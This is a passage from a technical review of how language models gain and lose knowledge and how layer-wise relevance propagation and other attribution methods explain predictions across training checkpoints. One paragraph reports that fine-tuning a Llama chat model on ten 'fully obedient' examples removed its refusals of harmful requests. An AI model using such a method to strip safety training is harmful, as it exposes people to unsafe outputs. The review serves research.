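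At each step they recorded the log probability ℓ of the phrase that correctly completed a test sentence. There were 1,800 test sentences. Some repeated the training text, some paraphrased it, and the rest required combining several sentences. The log probability jumped after each exposure and then declined. They measured how much of the gain remained t steps after the peak that followed the last exposure:

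R(t) = (ℓ at t − ℓ before the first exposure) / (ℓ at the peak − ℓ before the first exposure).

If ℓ rises from −10 to −6 and later falls to −9, a quarter of the gain remains. With natural logarithms, the rise to −6 makes the phrase about 55 times as probable, but its probability is still only 0.25%. The model would almost never produce it, so counting correct answers would miss the learning.

R(t) fell by roughly the same amount each time t doubled. Facts repeated word for word generally faded faster than paraphrased ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns to state a fact if exposures are so far apart that each gain disappears before the next one. Later checkpoints gained no more from an exposure than earlier ones, but the model with 7 billion weights gained more than the one with 1 billion.

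Output probabilities can also fail to reveal changes that prepare a model to learn. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on biographies of invented people. The models first learned how common each answer was, such as each birthplace, but not which answer belonged to which person. Their loss then stayed level for a long time before they began to learn facts about individuals.

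During this plateau, the models developed the attention patterns they needed to recall facts. The researchers showed this by copying attention patterns from different stages of one training run into new models. A new model given patterns from after the plateau began learning individual facts without going through a plateau.

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) tracked such internal changes in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 during continual training on invented biographies. At each checkpoint they looked for a knowledge circuit, a subset of the network's connections that on its own achieves more than 70% of the full model's performance on a set of facts. The circuits' structure changed quickly at first, then settled while their performance continued to improve. The models also learned new facts more efficiently when they already knew the subject than when the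 subject was entirely new.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), models learned facts fastest during fine-tuning when they already partly knew them but could not reliably state them. Some apparent learning in fine-tuning may therefore be better access to existing knowledge.

### Forgotten or out of reach

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. The researchers described the old knowledge as erased, but they had measured only the models' outputs.

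Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether such knowledge could still be recovered. They pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps.

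They then retrained a copy of each checkpoint for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The training half did not contain the answers to the test half, so the copy could not relearn them from it. Accuracy on the test half was nearly 100% after the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end of training on the new people. Almost all of the old facts had survived, although without retraining the model answered only about 20% of the old questions correctly.

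Zheng and colleagues report a similar recovery in a Llama chat model. Training on ten examples that gave the model a new, fully obedient identity cut its score for refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model might learn a general habit of refusing from ten examples. To rule this out, the experiment would need a comparison with a model that never had safety training.

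Recovery without retraining on old material is stronger evidence that knowledge survived. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled only those of group B. Recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly returned as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. The model saw nothing about group A during fine-tuning, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

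They explain this with a simplified memory in which the vector for each person is

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e.

Here μ is a direction shared by everyone, e is specific to the person, and α sets the balance between them. Learning a fact about one person also moves another person's representation, in proportion to the overlap between their vectors. That overlap is about α for any two people, so the old representations all shift together.

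Suppose the correct answer for someone in group A has a score of 5, the other answers typical of group A score at most 3, and those typical of group B score 1. If the shift adds 6 to every group B answer, those answers score 7 and the model answers wrongly. But the correct answer still ranks first among the group A answers, so the shift has hidden the fact without erasing it.

Transformers also rescale their representations to a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the part specific to each person. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them and training reverses it. Smaller changes affecting individual old facts continue to accumulate and cause the later, lasting decline.

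Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the shared shift, which eliminated the collapse in the transformer trained on invented people. In a pretrained language model, they restored recall of old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. When the new answers resembled those of both groups, forgetting was slow and steady rather than sudden.

Hidden and lost knowledge can coexist in one model. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) examined image classifiers trained on one task after another. Using a linear map to bring the later representations back towards the earlier ones restored most of the probes' accuracy on the first task, but some of the loss remained with nearly every training method. The remaining loss could be due to information that was gone or information that a linear map couldn't recover.

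### Facts that nobody listed

A part-of-speech probe can tag sentences nobody anticipated, because its labels form a short, fixed list. No such list exists for facts, so a probe that identifies people's birthplaces can't detect that a model has learned who governs Mars.

*LUMOS* (2026) trains a single probe to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones regardless of subject, so researchers don't need a separate probe for each kind of fact. They still have to supply each question and its correct answer, but the incorrect answer comes from the model's own responses where possible.

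The same limit applies to questions put directly to the model. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tests the model on the same ten manually prepared questions about each entity after every pass through the new text. It counts an entity as forgotten if the model's average score on those questions falls from at least 60% to below 60%. A fall from 61% to 59% therefore counts as forgetting, while a fall from 100% to 61% counts as retention.

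Researchers can use the new training text to write questions about the facts it contains. It is much harder to prepare tests for what a model might lose, which could be anything it learned in pretraining, or for false generalisations that the text never states.

A probe that detected familiarity regardless of subject would avoid this problem. But probes trained to do this easily pick up differences in topic or date between familiar and unfamiliar texts instead. After correcting for such differences, Braun could not detect familiarity even in models deliberately trained on the test items. One result initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but not after he accounted for uncertainty in the correction (p = 0.0745). It is still unknown whether models represent familiarity in a form that a linear probe can read.

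Comparing output probabilities is a partial solution. A researcher can run two checkpoints on the same large body of text and list the tokens whose log probability changed most. This requires no labels, prepared questions or trained classifier, and it can reveal changes that nobody predicted.

Measuring token probabilities tests only what the chosen text contains, and the result depends on wording. Chang and colleagues found that after a model was exposed to a text, probability rose more for sentences copied from it than for paraphrases. A fall in probability also can't distinguish a hidden fact from an erased one, as group A's collapse and recovery show. A change in a token's probability doesn't show which of the preceding words caused it.

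## How layer-wise relevance propagation explains one prediction

Attribution methods score each input token by its contribution to one output, such as a classifier's score for "positive" or a language model's score for one candidate next token. Four common methods work as follows, where f(x) is the output for the input x.

- Leave-one-out removes token i and measures the change, f(x) − f(x without i). This takes an extra run of the model for every token.
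- Gradient times input multiplies each input number by the rate at which the output changes with it, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and adds up the results for each token's vector.
- Integrated gradients averages that rate along a straight path from a baseline, often all zeros, to the real input. It then multiplies the average by the distance travelled.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on back to the input.

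All four methods give the same scores on a linear model. For example, if the inputs are 1 and 2 and their weights are 3 and −1, the output is 3·1 − 1·2 = 1. With a baseline of zero, the first input gets a score of 3 because it raised the output by 3, and the second gets −2 because it lowered the output by 2. The scores start to differ when the model is no longer linear.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

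Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed LRP to find out which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. They call each unit's share of the output its relevance, R, and require the total to stay the same in every layer:

f(x) = Σ R (last layer) = … = Σ R (first layer).

This is the conservation principle. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that it allows more than one way to divide the output. In the linear example, we could ignore the signs and divide the output in proportion to the size of each contribution, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 1, but they credit the second input with raising an output that it lowered.

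LRP therefore needs a rule for dividing relevance as well. During prediction, unit i with activation aᵢ contributes aᵢwᵢₖ to unit k, where wᵢₖ is the weight between them, and unit k receives the total zₖ = Σ aᵢwᵢₖ. The basic rule divides unit k's relevance in the same proportions:

R(i from k) = (aᵢwᵢₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ.

The relevance of unit i is the sum of the shares it receives from all the units it feeds. The shares of each Rₖ add up to 1, so total relevance is conserved. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) derives the rule from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus one term for each input. For a linear layer with a reference point of zero, the term for input i is exactly aᵢwᵢₖ.

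In a two-layer example, two hidden units receive the inputs 1 and 2. Unit A has weights 3 and −1, so its activation is 1. Unit B has weights 1 and 1, so its activation is 3. The output is 2A + B = 5, so unit A's relevance is 2 and unit B's is 3. LRP divides unit A's relevance into 6 for the first input and −4 for the second, and unit B's into 1 and 2. The first input's total relevance is therefore 7 and the second's is −2, which add up to the output of 5. If a layer also applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, LRP passes the unit's relevance through unchanged.

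The rule fails when zₖ is close to zero. If the contributions are 3 and −2.99 and the unit's relevance is 1, the inputs receive 300 and −299. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator:

R(i from k) = aᵢwᵢₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ.

With ε = 0.01, the inputs receive 150 and −149.5. The scores are smaller, but half the relevance is lost. In practice ε is usually tiny and absorbs little. Biases, the constants that many layers add to their totals, also absorb relevance. If the linear example had a bias of 1, its output would be 2. The inputs would still receive 3 and −2, and the bias would receive the remaining 1.

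### What attention requires

For a network built only from linear layers and units that set negative values to zero, LRP with a negligible ε gives the same scores as gradient times input. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient times input breaks conservation in two parts of a transformer.

One is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the activations hardly changes the result, so the gradient measures almost no effect. Ali and colleagues proved that the total relevance is multiplied by 1 − Var/(Var + δ), where Var is the variance of the activations and δ is a small constant in the layer. If Var is 1 and δ is 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance remains.

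The other is attention. At each position, the model compares a query vector with a key vector for every token it can attend to. The softmax function turns the comparison scores sᵢ into positive weights pᵢ that add up to 1. The output is y = Σ pᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a value vector computed from token i. A token can therefore affect the output through its value vector or through the weights.

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants when computing the explanation. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and the usual rule applies with pᵢ as the weights. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". To test the method, the researchers replaced every token with a placeholder, restored the tokens in order of relevance, and averaged the model's probability for the correct class over the restoration steps. On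 SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the average was 0.847 with gradient times input and 0.908 with both changes. The normalisation change alone gave 0.907, almost all of the gain, while the attention change alone gave 0.855. On whole IMDB reviews, the attention change alone did slightly worse than gradient times input.

CP-LRP sends no relevance through queries and keys, so it misses a word's influence on where the model attends. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, add rules for that route. When the network multiplies two quantities, each receives half of the product's relevance. For the softmax, the rule is

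R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σⱼ R(pⱼ)).

Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and 0. The output is 3, and suppose its relevance is also 3. CP-LRP assigns all of this relevance to the first token's value. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 to that value and 1.5 to the first attention weight. If the comparison scores behind the weights are 1.1 and 0, the softmax rule passes 0.41 to the first score, which is split equally between the query and the key. The other 1.09 is lost at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by comparing it to a bias, because a softmax whose inputs are all zero gives every token an equal weight rather than zero.

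The softmax rule makes the explanation depend on a constant added to all the comparison scores, even though adding it doesn't change the prediction. For example, scores of 0 and −1.1 produce the same attention weights as 1.1 and 0, but with the first pair, the rule would give the 0.41 to the second token's score.

According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing rules, including both variants, ignore positional encoding, which is the information about word order that the model combines with its tokens. This violates conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to a token's position.

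### Explaining predictions without task labels

LRP can start from any output the researcher chooses, although the third premise of the 2020 argument restricted attribution methods to supervised predictions. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes how LRP can give separate scores for every possible class in a text classifier, including classes the model rejected. Achtibat and colleagues applied AttnLRP to next-word prediction on Wikipedia text, a task that needs no labels.

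In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explained the difference between a model's scores for the singular and plural forms of a verb. This is often more informative than explaining one score, because subtracting the scores cancels the contributions of words that would make any verb likely. Each explanation still applies to only one input.

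### How researchers test faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if its scores reflect what the model's output depended on. In a deletion test, a researcher removes the highest-scoring tokens first and records how quickly the output falls. The researcher then repeats the test starting with the lowest-scoring tokens, whose removal should make little difference. The area between the two curves measures how well the method separates important tokens from unimportant ones. Insertion tests start from an empty text and add tokens back, as Ali and colleagues did.

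Achtibat and colleagues report this area for LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Higher is better.

| Method | Sentiment of IMDB reviews | Next word in Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Deleting tokens creates texts unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may fall because the text is strange. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a gentler test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. They found that this favours methods with high average scores. If one method scores two tokens 0.8 and 0.2 and another scores them 0.9 and 0.7, both rank the tokens the same way, but the first keeps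 1 token on average and the second keeps 1.6. They correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected number of tokens. With the correction, their own gradient-based method did well when they removed the important tokens, but no method was consistently best when they kept only those tokens.

Another approach uses a task where the right answer seems clear. Arras and colleagues collected 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. The table gives the percentage that passed this check, counting only sentences where the model chose the correct verb form.

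| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |

AttnLRP is far ahead on Llama but slightly behind CP-LRP on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. ALTI-Logit beat both on GPT-2 with 86.7%. On a different measure, which required a positive score for the subject and zero or negative scores for all other words, nearly every method did worse than random. Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure was flawed, since other words can also support the right verb form. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the percentages in the table, because a faithful method would look wrong if the model picked the right verb partly by reading a determiner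 such as "these".

Researchers can test a method without assuming the right answer by checking whether its scores correlate with leave-one-out scores. But if a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word alone is enough for the model to call it positive, removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0. A method that gives each word half the credit would disagree with leave-one-out but do well in a deletion test, because the output drops sharply once both words are gone. Deletion tests also use only the order of the scores, whereas a correlation depends on their sizes, so a method can do well on one test and badly on the other even when neither test contains an error.

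### Where the two variants of LRP disagree

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether LRP is a good substitute for leave-one-out. It starts with implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that compute the same function receive the same explanations. The paper uses the function x₁ · x₂ · x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 to prove that AttnLRP's rule for products lacks this property. Earlier work had shown the same for LRP in other kinds of layer.

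The output is 24 however we group the multiplication. If the network computes (2 · 3) · 4, the rule assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product 2 · 3, then splits the product's share equally, giving 6 to the 2 and 6 to the 3. If the network computes 2 · (3 · 4), the 2 receives 12 instead of 6.

| Method | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP's product rule, (2 · 3) · 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
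| AttnLRP's product rule, 2 · (3 · 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, either grouping | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out, either grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 |

To see how much this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues trained a one-layer attention model without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits. Without the softmax, the model can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. They gave the two versions the same weights, so both made the same predictions, but AttnLRP's scores for them had a correlation of only 0.79. Both sets of scores had almost no correlation with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can be unaffected by the order and still disagree with leave-one-out. A standard transformer applies a softmax between the two multiplications and can't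 reorder them, so the experiment demonstrates a flaw in the rule but doesn't measure its effect on ordinary language models.

They then compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on two BERT sentiment classifiers, one for SST sentences and one for IMDB reviews. The correlation with leave-one-out is an average over texts, and the last column is the area between the two deletion curves.

| Data | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Deletion test |
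|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST | Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | Integrated gradients | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP does slightly better in the deletion test. On IMDB, CP-LRP is ahead on both measures, though only barely on the correlation with leave-one-out, which doesn't fit the general trade-off that You et al. describe. AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 on SST also means little, because the deletion result ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 when the researchers switched to the CP-LRP rule in one layer at a time.

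AttnLRP's low correlation on SST is attributed to its softmax rule, which relies on the slope of the softmax at the current comparison scores. That slope can be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed. Holding the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and later layers. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. With AttnLRP in the first two layers and the CP-LRP rule in layers 3 to 12, the correlation on SST was 0.53 and the deletion result was 0.95.

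One reason not to treat leave-one-out as the truth is that, in the deletion test on IMDB, its ranking separated important from unimportant text only about half as well as either variant of LRP. Part of the difference may be because the test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removed single tokens. Still, long reviews usually express an opinion more than once, and leave-one-out overlooks repeated evidence. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore shows that LRP is a poor approximation of single-token removal, but not that it has misidentified the words the model relied on.

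### Explanations of models that have learned nothing

An explanation method can produce plausible results that depend little on what the model learned. To test for this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and recomputed the explanations (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). Some saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered, barely changed, so they must have depended mostly on the image and the network's architecture.

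An explanation method would be useless for studying training if its scores stayed the same when random numbers replaced the model's learned weights. The scores would also stay the same between two checkpoints, and a researcher might conclude that fine-tuning had not changed which words the model relies on. Before using a method for this purpose, researchers should check that it can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

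Language models have a similar problem. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. The classifiers did no better than guessing. They then applied six attribution methods, not including LRP, and recorded the highest-scoring token in each sequence. The random labels gave no reason for one position to come top more often than another, but gradient size in ModernBERT strongly favoured the first token, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. For every combination of model, method and dataset, the results differed significantly from random choice.

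The explanations could still be correct, because a classifier that only guesses still computes some function of its input, and its output may really depend more on the first token. However, the methods disagreed with one another on the same models, so the models can't be the only source of the preferences. If early tokens have high scores after fine-tuning on film reviews, a researcher needs to compare them with scores from a model fine-tuned on shuffled labels to know whether the reviews contributed to them.

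Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) tested LRP in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They trained a transformer to predict how altering one gene affects others in simulated cells, where they knew every link between genes. LRP scores from the trained model recovered more of the true links than scores from models with random weights, so the scores depended on what the model had learned. But outperforming an untrained model is a weak test. When the researchers assumed that an analyst knew the links only for the six most strongly affected genes, the scores did not match the true links significantly better than they matched randomly rewired ones.

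### What one score per token can't express

However good its rules are, a method that gives each token one number cannot always both match leave-one-out scores and satisfy conservation. In the review with "superb" and "brilliant", suppose the output is 1 if either word is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives both words 0, but conservation requires their scores to add up to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a broader result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers methods, such as integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. For moderately rich classes of models, using these scores to infer how the output would respond to a change in the input can be no better than random guessing. For example, if a model f has only one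 input, that input's score must equal f(x) minus the baseline output whether f is rising or falling at x, so the score doesn't show which way the output would move if the input increased slightly. The theorems assume that a score depends only on the function a model computes, so they don't directly cover LRP, but the one-input example applies to any method that obeys conservation.

Scoring groups of tokens removes some of these limits. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used an extension of LRP that assigns relevance to combinations of inputs. They studied pairs of closely related blood cells that share two characteristic genes. The shared genes had almost no relevance by themselves, but often had considerable relevance when the researchers included their interactions with the cell's other genes. Scoring every possible group is difficult, however, because even a text of 20 tokens has more than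 a million.

### The case for LRP

LRP takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas leave-one-out needs 1,000 extra runs for a text of 1,000 tokens. This makes it practical to explain thousands of predictions with LRP. The method is also becoming easier to apply to new models. Lee and Millan Arias defined rules for 47 basic mathematical operations instead of whole layers, and these rules covered 99.92% of the steps in 15 architectures without model-specific code.

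LRP also scores every unit inside the network, which leave-one-out can do only by removing units one at a time. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP on the small language model Phi-1.5 to find the neurons most relevant to predicting "Arctic" after "Ice bears live in the". One of these neurons responded to text about cold. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron that responded to text about sweets, the model continued the prompt with a candy store. The example shows how relevance scores can guide an intervention, but not how much the cold neuron mattered by itself, because the researchers changed both neurons at once.

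The 2026 evidence on faithfulness is favourable, but it comes from gene data rather than ordinary text. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran deletion tests on versions of Pythia and Gemma 2 that other researchers had adapted to read cells as lists of gene names, and on scGPT, a transformer designed for gene data. The table gives the area between the two deletion curves.

| Method | Pythia (410 million weights) | Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) | scGPT |
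|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |

Both versions of LRP beat every other method on all three models, although integrated gradients came close on Pythia. The better rule for attention again varied by model. In the model of altered genes, the researchers also removed the input that identified the altered gene. LRP's relevance for that input had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the resulting changes in the output, so here LRP agreed well with a form of leave-one-out that removes an entire source of information. Replacing AttnLRP's rule with fixed attention weights in part of the model hardly changed the ranking of the inputs, with rank correlations of 0.95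 or more.

LRP is a reasonable way to find the tokens that mattered most to one prediction, provided the researcher has tested the chosen rules on that model. The order of the scores is more reliable than their sizes. The sizes depend on choices such as how to divide the relevance of a product between its factors, so a token with twice the relevance of another did not necessarily have twice the effect.

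## Comparing explanations of predictions between checkpoints

A researcher could apply LRP at each checkpoint and see whether the model comes to rely on different tokens. Rethmeier and colleagues argued that this would not explain transfer, because methods that explain a prediction score "require supervised models" and explain only individual examples. The first reason is wrong for language models. The second is true of a single explanation, but a researcher can average thousands of them.

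### Attribution without labels

Achtibat and colleagues used LRP to explain next-word predictions without labels. Researchers had also explained such predictions before 2020. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) cite a 2018 study in which Calvillo and Crocker applied LRP to recurrent language models in a small artificial setting. *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2023) applied LRP to translation systems trained without translated sentence pairs.

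Rethmeier and colleagues could therefore have explained next-word predictions at each of their three pretraining checkpoints. Comparing the network before and after fine-tuning would have been harder, because they replaced next-word prediction with a sentiment classifier, and the pretrained network had no sentiment score to explain. They could have attached the original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned network, as Mosbach and colleagues did with their own models, but that layer may no longer fit the fine-tuned representations. Models that still generate text after fine-tuning avoid this problem because they compute next-token scores at every stage.

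### Deciding what to explain

Each explanation still covers one score for one input. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens computes 50 million scores for a text of 1,000 tokens, and the researcher has to choose which ones to explain. If the model generated the text, the researcher must also decide how to treat the tokens generated so far, which are both outputs of the model and inputs to its next prediction.

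Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, illustrates this with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If any earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which helps to predict the next word. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both explanations can be correct, but they answer different questions. Nguyen therefore asks researchers to specify five things:

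- the score, such as a token's raw score or its probability;
- what stays fixed while they compute the explanation;
- the output they want to explain, such as one token or a whole answer;
- the process that generates the output;
- the tokens that can receive credit.

To measure how much these choices matter, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the short answers that the open model OLMoE gave to 120 factual questions. The tokens the model had already written received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. The rest went to the system prompt and formatting tokens. These figures understate the prompt's influence on the answer, because the prompt also influenced the tokens the model had already written.

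When Nguyen held the written tokens fixed and credited only the prompt, the order of the prompt tokens changed as well. Its rank correlation with the original order was 0.63. Explaining a token's log probability instead of its raw score had a similar effect, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The log probability of "noir" is

log p(noir) = s(noir) − log Σ exp(s(v)),

where s is the raw score and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If a later checkpoint gives "blanc" a higher score, the explanation of this quantity can change even if nothing about the score for "noir" has changed.

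These results are for one method and mostly one model, but they imply that to isolate the effect of training, a researcher has to give every checkpoint the same text and explain the same score. If each checkpoint writes its own answer, the explanations concern different outputs and different inputs.

Numerical error can also look like a change between checkpoints. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and the selection can change abruptly along the path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the real input. With 200 steps on this path, the sum of the attributions differed from its correct value by a median of 47%. Keeping the selection of experts fixed reduced the error to 17%. A difference between checkpoints that is smaller than such errors is weak evidence of a real change.

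### Averaging over many inputs

A translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and the words it has already translated. Voita and colleagues used LRP to measure how much each of these contributes. Their version of LRP gives every token positive relevance, so they could scale the relevance for each prediction to add up to 1:

R(source) + R(words already translated) = 1.

If three source words receive scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the source's share is their sum, 0.6. This share has the same meaning for every sentence, so it could be averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs. Individual heatmaps would be much harder to combine, because a word in one sentence usually has no counterpart in another.

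They repeated the measurement throughout the training of an English–French model. At first, the source's share fell and the relevance became concentrated on fewer tokens, but then both trends reversed. By about 20,000 batches, the distribution of relevance over tokens was close to its final form. A researcher can track these changes without inspecting heatmaps by hand, which addresses Rethmeier and colleagues' complaint that per-instance explanation is laborious.

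The curve is harder to interpret because Voita and colleagues explained whichever word the model scored highest, which can differ between checkpoints. An early checkpoint might predict a common word such as "de" where a later one predicts a noun that depends more on the source. The source's share would then change partly because the predicted word had changed. Explaining the same word at every checkpoint, such as the one in a human translation, would avoid this.

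Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If the source's share rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in half the sentences and falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in the rest, the average stays at 0.6.

### Following failures through later training

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explained the same choice between two tokens at successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion weights. After pretraining, its developers trained it in three more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes its own responses and receives a reward for those that pass an automatic check.

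The test prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. One prompt asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, without commas. A small Qwen3 model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have let it continue correctly. Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain the difference

Δ = s(wrong token) − s(alternative).

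Positive relevance favours the wrong token and negative relevance favours the alternative. The word "commas" in the prompt had no negative relevance in the small model, but it did in a larger Qwen3 model. Across 60 failures on four benchmarks, masking the highest-scoring tokens always stopped the model from preferring the wrong token, and this took an average of 1.7 tokens.

Tan and colleagues collected failures from Olmo at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning and explained the same pairs of tokens at later checkpoints. They summed the relevance of three parts of the text: the constraint (such as "no commas"), the rest of the request, and the answer so far. The average Δ fell as training continued. Relevance moved away from the wrong token most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly in the rest of the request and the answer so far, and shifted again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. The relevance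 of the constraint fell more steadily. Preference optimisation shifted the relevance of all three parts further towards the alternative, while reinforcement learning had only a modest effect.

Tan and colleagues conclude that early fine-tuning made the model attend more to the task and depend less on continuing its own text. They point out that relevance shifted at the same times as Δ. But this is weak evidence, because relevance roughly adds up to Δ and so has to fall somewhere when Δ falls.

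The division among the three parts adds information, but it depends on how the researchers scale the scores. Tan and colleagues divide the scores in each text by the size of the largest one. Suppose one token in the answer has a relevance of 4 and the word "commas" has −1. If the answer token's relevance falls to 2 and that of "commas" stays the same, the scaled relevance of "commas" goes from −0.25 to −0.5. The constraint would seem to have gained influence, even though only the answer token's relevance had changed.

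The selected failures are also unlikely to be typical. On IFEval, Tan and colleagues could analyse only 20.8% of the 265 failures they collected from the Qwen3 models. They excluded most of the others because they found no single alternative token that would have led the model back to a correct response. A response that fails because of its overall plan may have no such token. The number of usable cases is unclear, since 20.8% of 265 is 55, but an appendix gives the full set as 21. The usable share may differ for Olmo.

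The selected failures show only part of the model's performance on IFEval. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, gives the model's score on the whole benchmark after each training stage.

| Stage | IFEval score after the stage | Relevance in the selected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.9 | Largest shifts towards the alternative |
| Preference optimisation | 75.9 | Further shift in all three parts |
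| Reinforcement learning | 88.2 | Modest shift |

During preference optimisation, relevance in the selected failures moved in the right direction while the overall score fell slightly. During reinforcement learning, relevance changed little while the score rose by 12 points.

Tan and colleagues offer two reasons for the modest effect of reinforcement learning. The first is that this stage focuses on multi-step reasoning and targets instruction following less directly than supervised fine-tuning does. The developers' report contradicts this, because 30,186 of the 104,869 prompts in this stage were instruction-following prompts, with constraints drawn partly from IFEval itself. The second, that earlier training had already corrected many of the selected failures, is more plausible. The sample excluded failures that first appeared after step 1,000, so the analysis could not show how reinforcement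 learning fixed them. Tan and colleagues also switched off written reasoning for IFEval, while Olmo's benchmark scores include it, so some of the improvement in those scores may have come from better reasoning before the answer.

### Would the failures have improved anyway?

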